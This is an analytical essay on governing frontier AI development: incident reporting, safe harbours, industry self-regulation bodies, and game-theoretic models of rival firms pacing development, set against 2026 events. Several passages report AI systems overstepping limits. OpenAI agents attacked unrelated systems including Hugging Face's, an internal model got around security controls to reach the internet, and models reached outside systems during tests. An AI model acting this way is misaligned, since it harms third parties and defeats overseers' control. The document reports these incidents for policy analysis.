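Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not if it involved an accident or a crime. An AI version could send reports to a body separate from the enforcement agency. Keeping them anonymous would be hard, because there are so few leading developers that the details of an incident might reveal the company.

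Employees also need protection, since their managers may prefer them to stay silent. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied US states that adopted an exception to the general freedom to dismiss staff, barring employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the exception explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Protections in statutes also improved safety, but only when the penalties for retaliation were strong enough. Whistleblower laws for AI may therefore achieve little if the fines are trivial to a large developer.

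#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a firm that meets certain conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers one to firms that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and promptly correct it. The agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but can still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

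Similar conditions would suit AI. A developer might qualify if an independent auditor had approved its testing and it reported the incident on time and fixed the problem. The government could also exempt qualifying developers from restrictions that follow a rival's accident, unless the investigation found the same fault in their systems. In the earlier extension of Scholz's game, even an unreliable exemption restored a firm's reason to comply.

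The conditions of a safe harbour need regular revision, or companies will do only what the list requires. A safe harbour also works poorly for risks that nobody knows how to test for, since a company could meet every condition and still be dangerous.

#### Inspection based on a firm's record

A regulator can reward careful companies by inspecting them less than careless ones. OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program, for example, directs extra inspections at employers with especially bad records. Rutgers' *Addressing Worker Safety and Health through the Lens of Strategic Enforcement* (2024) covers this program among other enforcement tools.

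Suppose a regulator has 100 days a year to inspect ten AI companies, and each day has a 5% chance of revealing a serious violation if there is one. Ten days at each company would catch a violator 40% of the time. If the regulator instead spends 5 days at each of the eight companies with good records and 30 at each of the other two, it would catch a violator 23% of the time in the first group and 79% in the second. This is a better use of its time if past conduct predicts future conduct.

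A company may have a clean record only because it hides its failures. The regulator should therefore count incidents that a company reports itself much less heavily than those that others uncover. Otherwise a company like Anthropic, which disclosed four incidents in 2026, would get more inspections than a rival that looked for none.

#### Positive incentives

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards are more realistic than mandates in the current US political climate. Its proposals include tax credits for safety research, a discount for customers who buy certified AI systems, and priority in government purchasing for companies that lead on safety. Arbel would also create a presidential medal for safety research and require winners to publish some of their methods or tools.

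Rewarding careful firms can end a race, just as penalizing careless ones can. In the first two-firm example, a firm earns 2 more by being careless than by being careful, so a government contract worth more than 2 and open only to careful firms would reverse the incentive. The government would have to keep paying as long as firms were careful, whereas it seldom has to collect a penalty that deters carelessness. Purchasing is cheaper than a subsidy because the government needs to buy AI systems anyway.

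Tax credits could change how a company divides its resources. Arbel notes that OpenAI's safety team received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power after being promised 20%. Deciding what counts as safety research is difficult, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. Arbel thinks a modest credit would give companies little reason to disguise other work as safety research. This seems optimistic, since relabelling work they would have done anyway takes very little effort.

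The evidence for rewards is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an OSHA programme that recognises employers with good safety systems. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but workplaces generally need below-average rates to join, so the programme may mostly recognise employers that were already safe. Arbel also cites an estimate that a national award for quality returned $820 in benefits for every dollar it cost, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the estimate.

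### Whether leniency invites capture

All these tools give officials discretion, and to outsiders a responsive regulator can look much like a captured one. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, accept that the conditions under which a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. The usual safeguards are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and have one agency oversee several industries, but these also make cooperation harder.

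They argue that some capture is desirable. In a hypothetical version of Scholz's game, being strict reduces pollution by an extra 10 tons if the firm complies and 25 tons if it evades, and costs the firm an extra $2 million in either case. An agency that cares only about pollution is always strict. If the agency treats $1 million of the firm's money as equal to 8 tons of pollution, the $2 million counts as 16 tons, so the agency is flexible with a compliant firm and strict with an evader, which is the strategy recommended in responsive regulation. If it treats $1 million as equal to 13 tons, the $2 million counts as 26 tons and the agency is lenient with everyone.

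To keep sympathy from going that far, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups a formal role in enforcement. A group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations, and could go to court if the regulator ignored a violation. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Other groups should be able to compete for the role, so that a firm gains little by capturing whichever group holds it.

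Such groups don't have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote technical standards. The standards body still warned it when other committees took up matters that affected consumers, because the federation would probably have found out later and caused political trouble.

The case for this arrangement is, in its proponents' own words, "purely theoretical", and Scholz's evidence from workplace safety is a reason for doubt. If the people a rule is meant to protect oppose cooperation even where it reduces injuries, giving them a veto could push the regulator back towards treating every firm strictly. Public Citizen, which is suing to halt the development of the most advanced models, would be unlikely to help reward careful developers. AI regulators also handle information that could help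 attackers, such as unrepaired security flaws, and every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak.

A narrower role would avoid much of this. A few representatives with security clearance could review closed cases, ask the regulator why it had been lenient, and take it to court if it repeatedly forgave companies that had hidden incidents. They would have no veto over individual settlements, so the regulator could still keep its promises to companies that had reported honestly.

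## Voluntary commitments and industry self-policing

Companies can also agree on safety rules among themselves and punish those that break them. They know their technology better than officials do, and all would suffer if one company's accident led to a crackdown. But each company would still save money by breaking the rules while the others kept them, so self-policing needs a way to make promises binding.

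### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The table relates each factor to the two-firm game and gives examples of what could strengthen that factor.

| Factor | Change in the game | What it could require in practice |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm thinks its rival is likelier to be careful | Explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit, paying people who find flaws |
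| Shared upside | Mutual care pays more | Joint safety research, customers who pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful firm costs less | Shared solutions to safety problems, early access to new chips for careful firms |
| Low advantage | Being the only careless firm pays less | Fines, legal liability |
| Shared downside | Mutual carelessness pays less | Liability, better evidence of what a race could lead to |

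In the earlier assurance game, a firm does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in the direction that favors care lowers this threshold to one-half. For example, a fine that cuts the payoff for being the only careless firm from 5 to 4 helps as much as a subsidy that raises the payoff for mutual care from 6 to 7.

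In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual care can become stable only if firms gain more when both are careful (shared upside) or gain less from being careless when a rival is careful (low advantage). A firm with a careful rival earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being careless, so one of those payoffs has to change. Suppose an industry fund instead compensated any firm that was careful alone, raising its payoff from 1 to 4. Each firm would then want to be careful if its rival was careless, but careless if its rival was careful, so the likely result is one careful firm and one careless firm.

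Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust by opening up to each other gradually, so that no company has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. Two companies might start by exchanging their test results for one kind of risk, and let each other's engineers examine their security only after a year of honest exchanges. They would have to do this without breaking antitrust law or revealing anything that would help attackers.

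### A pledge that companies can refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to the earlier model of two developers racing for a large prize. Before the race, each developer decides whether to sign a promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both sign. A developer that then breaks it faces punishment from its rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union. A developer that refuses to sign can be careless without penalty.

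An honest signatory is careful only if its rival has signed too. If the rival refuses, both are careless, so the refuser can't take advantage of the signatory's caution. In the earlier payoff table for this race, where a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, two careful developers earn 1 each whatever the risk of disaster. Two careless ones earn 1.2 each at a 20% risk, which makes refusing to sign more profitable, but only 0.75 each at a 50% risk, which makes signing more profitable. If signing costs nothing, the switch comes at a risk of one-third, the same point at which the two developers become better off both being careful.

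Punishing all carelessness can lead to over-regulation. When Han and colleagues modelled punishment that was effective and put little burden on the punisher, but left out the pledge, developers became careful in many low-risk races where they would have earned more by being careless. This is over-regulation by the model's measure, and adding a pledge that developers were free to refuse removed it. In races where care was the better joint choice but punishment put a heavy burden on the punisher, the pledge also led to less carelessness than punishment alone.

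A regulator using such a pledge wouldn't need to know how risky a new technology was, because developers would decide for themselves whether to take it. This works less well if outsiders bear some of the harm. In the earlier example that counted harm to outsiders, care became the better choice for society at a risk of 0.20, but developers would refuse the pledge until the risk reached 0.33. Developers in this model also learn by copying rivals that earn more, which would teach them little about a disaster that happens once in decades.

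#### Sanctions and detection

A pledge also has to deter companies from signing it and then cheating. At a 50% risk, an unpunished cheat earns 1.5 on average, while its honest rival earns almost nothing. In one of Han and colleagues' main examples, punishment slows the cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher can overtake the cheat. In another, the punisher loses all of its speed, and some cheats survive.

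Signatories may also leave punishing cheaters to others. Until somebody cheats, a signatory that would never punish anyone earns as much as one that would. Firms willing to punish can therefore become rare without anyone noticing, and cheating then becomes profitable again. An outside institution avoids this problem if it has the power to impose sanctions and a reason to do so.

The model leaves out undetected cheating. If we add it, and assume that a cheat loses the race if its rival catches it in time, cheating at a 50% risk is unprofitable when the chance of detection is above one-third. A chance of one-half would be enough at any level of risk where care is the better joint choice. But catching a cheat in time is demanding, because it must happen before the cheat releases its system, and slowing the company down afterwards achieves nothing. Honest companies also need protection, because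 at a 50% risk, a company would do better to refuse the pledge if it saw more than a 25% chance that its rival would sign, cheat and get away with it.

AI companies have only partly kept their public pledges so far. Most of these pledges had no penalties and little outside monitoring, so the companies' record is weak evidence about how well a binding pledge would work.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

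After the Three Mile Island accident, the owners of US nuclear plants realised that another accident at any plant could bring more restrictions on all of them. Trout describes them as "hostages of each other", a phrase from a history of the industry. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice.

INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. They typically spend about two weeks watching how a plant runs, then grade it and recommend improvements. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad grade embarrasses them in front of peers who understand what it means.

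A bad inspection can also cost an operator money. Operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and considers inspection results when setting premiums. Because they share the insurer's losses, operators have a financial interest in making sure the others are careful. Trout points out that a shareholder-owned insurer was already covering the industry's liability to the public before the accident, and takes the contrast as evidence that insurers owned by their customers are better at solving this kind of problem. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially as Trout works in the insurance business.

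Inspections could help keep all five firms careful in the earlier example of a shared crackdown. Suppose being careful costs each firm $8 million a year. If all five are careful, each avoids $13.6 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $5.6 million. But when the other four are careful, the fifth can save $8 million by being careless while adding only $2.9 million to its own expected losses. If inspectors would catch it 80% of the time, raising its premium by about $6.4 million when it is caught would cancel out this $5.1 million advantage. The threat of a crackdown is too weak to influence a firm acting alone, but it gives the group a reason to pay for inspections.

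INPO also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence. In one case, according to Trout, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Some scholars argue that operators keep up their self-policing only because stricter regulation is a constant threat. This threat differs from the indiscriminate crackdown in the earlier extension of Scholz's game because the industry can act together to prevent the stricter regulation.

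Trout calls INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and Askell and colleagues say it generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme. It is hard to measure how much of the improvement in safety was due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential, which makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

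### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

The chemical industry's crisis came in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. At first they assessed their own progress, with no compulsory outside checks and no formal penalties for falling short.

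King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, using the toxic release figures that US plants must report to the government, from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than usual for their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

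A firm with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label, and if nobody inspects it, it can get the label without paying to improve. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The slower improvement might instead reflect differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, but a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), allowed for such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

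Neither comparison would detect a benefit that members and non-members shared, such as better practices spreading through the whole industry. Toxic releases are also weak evidence of whether the programme prevented another Bhopal. But a government that had treated membership as proof that a firm was careful would have rewarded many of the wrong firms. The trade association later required its members to get outside certification.

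### The Frontier Model Forum and supervised self-regulation

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is more like the early version of Responsible Care than like INPO. Its members share research and information about risks, but it doesn't inspect or punish them. Trout thinks it may be the beginning of an INPO equivalent, with "a very long way to go".

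In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes giving the forum legal powers and putting it under a government agency. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Firms must join to trade securities, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine brokers or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules, and firms can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to the courts.

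The table compares Thomas's proposed body with the three existing schemes.

| | Checks on members | Penalties | Can a company stay out? | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Regular inspections | Bad grades, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Only by giving up its policy with the joint insurer | The NRC can revoke licences |
| Responsible Care at first | Self-assessment | None | Yes | None |
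| Frontier Model Forum | None | None | Yes | None |
| Thomas's proposal | Tests and audits | Fines, suspension of models, bans | No | An agency approves rules and can enforce them itself |

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body with compulsory membership for US developers that have a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only a handful of models reach. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, including use inside the company that made them. If the body was slow to write a rule, the agency overseeing it could set a deadline and then impose its own. A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for the system, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw funding.

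Compulsory membership removes the freedom to stay out, which is the main attraction of the pledge in Han and colleagues' model. Compulsory membership makes sense for catastrophic risks, because a company that stayed out would endanger everyone else. For products that would mainly harm the company that makes them, a voluntary pledge would be less likely to lead to over-regulation.

#### Capture

Capture is an obvious danger when companies are in charge of their own rules. Thomas cites a 1994 scandal in which US stock dealers, who then policed themselves, had kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. Under Thomas's plan, independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and new members would need majority support from both groups.

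An AI self-regulatory body might have only a dozen members, so each would have far more influence than a typical broker has over FINRA. Thomas replies that a small industry is also easier for the agency and the public to watch. Thomas also argues that training a leading model already costs billions, so compliance costs can't keep out new competitors. This argument is less convincing because a rule can also exclude a competitor by requiring something that only existing members know how to do.

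Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, draws the more cautious lesson from finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Thomas's proposal partly meets this objection, since the agency could act whenever the industry body failed to, but the agency would still need enough expertise to recognise a failure.

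#### The body that companies are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body with industry funding, independent experts on its board and federal oversight (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The Trump administration was also considering a plan, but a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027.

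Stan reports that the new body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. This would go well beyond what the Frontier Model Forum does. But the companies had not said how they would enforce the standards, and without enforcement the body could repeat the early history of Responsible Care.

The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly setting up may not cover every important developer. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. If the organization's standards slow its members down, companies outside it will gain an advantage, and members will have a reason to weaken the standards or leave.

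Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence, one of the task force's leaders, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. But Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It could approve the organisation's rules but couldn't make them binding on a company that refused to join.

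### What AI has in common with nuclear power

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also hold for the leading AI companies. The companies are few and use similar methods, so an engineer from one could recognise bad practice at another. They also share a reputation, so each has a stake in how careful the others are.

Competition is the biggest difference. In 1979 most US electric utilities had a local monopoly, and they could usually pass the approved cost of safety improvements on to their customers. A utility didn't lose business by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn trade secrets worth billions. Thomas would therefore leave inspections to the body's own full-time staff and use people on loan from companies only to help write rules.

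An AI self-regulator would also have less outside support. It would have no equivalent of the NRC that could shut down a company for ignoring its inspectors, and no joint insurer that could charge careless members more. The White House's stated preference for self-policing makes stricter federal regulation a less convincing threat. State laws and lawsuits put some pressure on companies, but neither gives a self-regulator an authority to which it can refer a member that won't cooperate.

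Inspectors also need a definite standard to check against. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on how a reactor should run, but AI developers still disagree about which test results should stop a release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which people had to contribute jointly to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger point was, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha adds that older industries built trust over decades of practice, whereas AI companies may have to build it before their first disaster.

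Companies' safety policies rarely coordinate what they would do after a failure, and Mengesha suggests starting there. Each company would file a plan with a public registry, saying how it would respond to particular events. A developer might promise to suspend a certain kind of test if any rival's model escaped from one, and put up a $100 million bond that it would lose if it broke the promise. As with the pledge in Han and colleagues' model, companies would join voluntarily but be penalized for breaking their commitments. Officials would also know within days of an accident which companies had kept their promises, and could consider that before restricting them all.

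## When rival developers can slow down together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for the whole industry to develop AI more slowly. But each had a reason to wait for the others, since a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when two companies that care only about profit will pace without a government making them. Pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety advances, while racing means developing at full speed.

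### When pacing pays

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its AI becomes more capable at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits for good. If both firms start at the threshold, they exceed it as soon as they race but stay on it if they pace at speed *g*.

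A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β per unit of time if both race, and by *g*(α − β) if both pace. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but it lets both avoid the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when a firm is above the threshold.

That loss of growth is the lower of two cutoffs. If the hazard is below it, the firms race, and no threat can hold them to permanent pacing. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm gives up by pacing when its rival races regardless. If the hazard is above it, a firm in the lead would rather hold back for a while even against a rival that never slows down, so universal racing, in which both firms race whatever their positions, is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

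Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's discounted future profit as a multiple of its current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one time unit above the threshold | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
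| 0.3 | 26% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In the top row, the firms race despite a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. Firms are therefore least likely to pace voluntarily when the danger is modest for shareholders, even though it may still be far too high for the public.

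Faster safety progress means developers lose less by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, and universal racing is ruled out at a hazard of 0.7. Funding safety research can therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on, as well as reducing the danger directly.

### Why going first can fail

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival, at an effective hazard of 0.9. (When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

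If the leader races at once, its payoff is 0.345. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If the rival also paces after catching up, the same formulas give the leader a payoff of 0.370. The leader should therefore pace first if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will join it.

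A leader has more to lose when the hazard is lower. At a hazard of 0.7, the same leader would do very slightly better by racing, even if it were certain its rival would pace after catching up. Pacing is easier to start between firms that are level.

Once both firms are pacing, each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, as in the earlier repeated game. The threat is credible up to the upper cutoff, because a firm's best response to a racing rival is then to race too. If each firm sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that cheats gains no lead before its rival responds, so the threat works whenever mutual pacing is worth more than mutual racing. But a false alarm would start a race that neither firm wanted. At a hazard of 0.7, that race would have an even chance of ending in disaster in the first unit of time.

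The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms would wait at most 0.07 time units before racing became the better choice. A voluntary slowdown is therefore much harder to sustain if AI is already far ahead of safety, as many supporters of a slowdown believe it is.

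### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how fast they are moving. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only at deployment, when it also starts to earn profits and create risk. A developer that cheats on a joint slowdown can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, it has built a lead that the rival can't close.

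The table shows the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formula with the same values as before.

| Hazard | Longest lag compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 time units |
| 0.7 | 0.20 time units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 time units |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

These time units don't correspond to weeks or months. With a discount rate of 3, a firm values a dollar of profit one unit away at 5 cents today. Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Mutual racing also remains a possible outcome at every lag, even when the hazard is above 1, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't make the industry safer by slowing down.

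The model assumes that an AI system is harmless until it is deployed, but in the incidents of 2026, AI models reached outside systems during their developers' own tests. If racing in secret puts a company in danger straight away, it is less attractive than the model implies, at least to a company that recognises the danger.

Companies can gain by giving up some of this secrecy. A firm that commits to revealing its internal progress gives its rival less reason to suspect it and can ask for the same in return. The firm only has to make its pace public, so it could keep its methods and model private.

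### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

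If the companies are between the two cutoffs, their position is closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that case, a declaration could be enough to start a slowdown if rivals believe it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

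Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX's AI division, said they agreed the same day.

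OpenAI had already linked its pace of development to safety in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In September, the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

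Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

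Under a law of this kind, as with a safety floor, no developer would have to go first. The government has already held back individual models, but it did not set a common speed for developers. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

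### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei announced alongside the second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving capabilities.

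Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so training will start later but with better methods.

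| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures from Lifland are medians of wide ranges. They assume the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The figures suggest that a repeated short wait slows progress more than a longer delay to one training run, because the repeated wait restricts the use of AI to build better AI.

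If Lifland's estimate is right and the delay barely changes when Anthropic's models reach dangerous capabilities, Anthropic probably gave up little of its technical lead, though it could still lose customers by releasing a product later. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

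The delay also came when Anthropic was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could stop all development for six weeks of the year and still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

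The delay may be more useful as a signal. In the two-firm model, a leader that slows down lets its rival show that it will do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training within a few months, but neither had publicly made its delay conditional on the other's, so this is not yet the conditional restraint in the model. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could raise *g* in the model, which would reduce what every developer gives up by pacing if Anthropic shared the results.

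### Checking the pace

Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any slowdown and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR's review shows that outsiders can learn something about how fast a company is moving internally. But METR was there by invitation, and a company that planned to cheat could withdraw it or hide a project. Evaluators would have to see all of a company's computing power, and rivals would have to hear promptly if the evaluators lost access.

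Companies also need to agree on what to limit. Amodei would restrict models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to do more with the same amount.

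*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a slowdown when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or pause because the law requires it. A shared auditor would help with hidden models, since it could compare companies without showing one company's work to another. But a failed test at one careless company would also stop the careful ones. A brief pause would make sense while the auditor checked whether other companies' models had the same fault, but a longer one would repeat the main defect of a crackdown by treating careful and careless companies alike.

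### More than two firms

A slowdown becomes more fragile as more companies have to take part. In the earlier assurance game, a firm needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. A single rival that is 90% likely to be careful meets that threshold. But if the firm has four such rivals, acting independently, and any one of them can spoil the arrangement, the chance that all four are careful is only 66%, just below the threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that more competitors mean more speed.

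Companies that are far behind don't have to join a slowdown at first, because the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the most capable firm. But a slowdown by the leaders lets the others catch up, so more companies must agree over time. An agreement that covered only today's leaders would need a way to bring in each new company before it caught up.

### Foreign rivals

Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If US companies halved their speed while Chinese companies advanced at the original US speed, that lead would last 12 to 24 months, and the US companies would have delayed their progress by 6 to 12 months when it ran out. However much they slow down, they can't delay by more than their lead without being overtaken.

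A lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a shorter slowdown than supporters want. In the September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of that size could provide a year at most. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that an agreement with China is therefore probably essential. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, US companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

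Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and hopes to extend the lead over China by slowing it down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act. Anthropic has also argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from US models, a US slowdown would also slow them somewhat.

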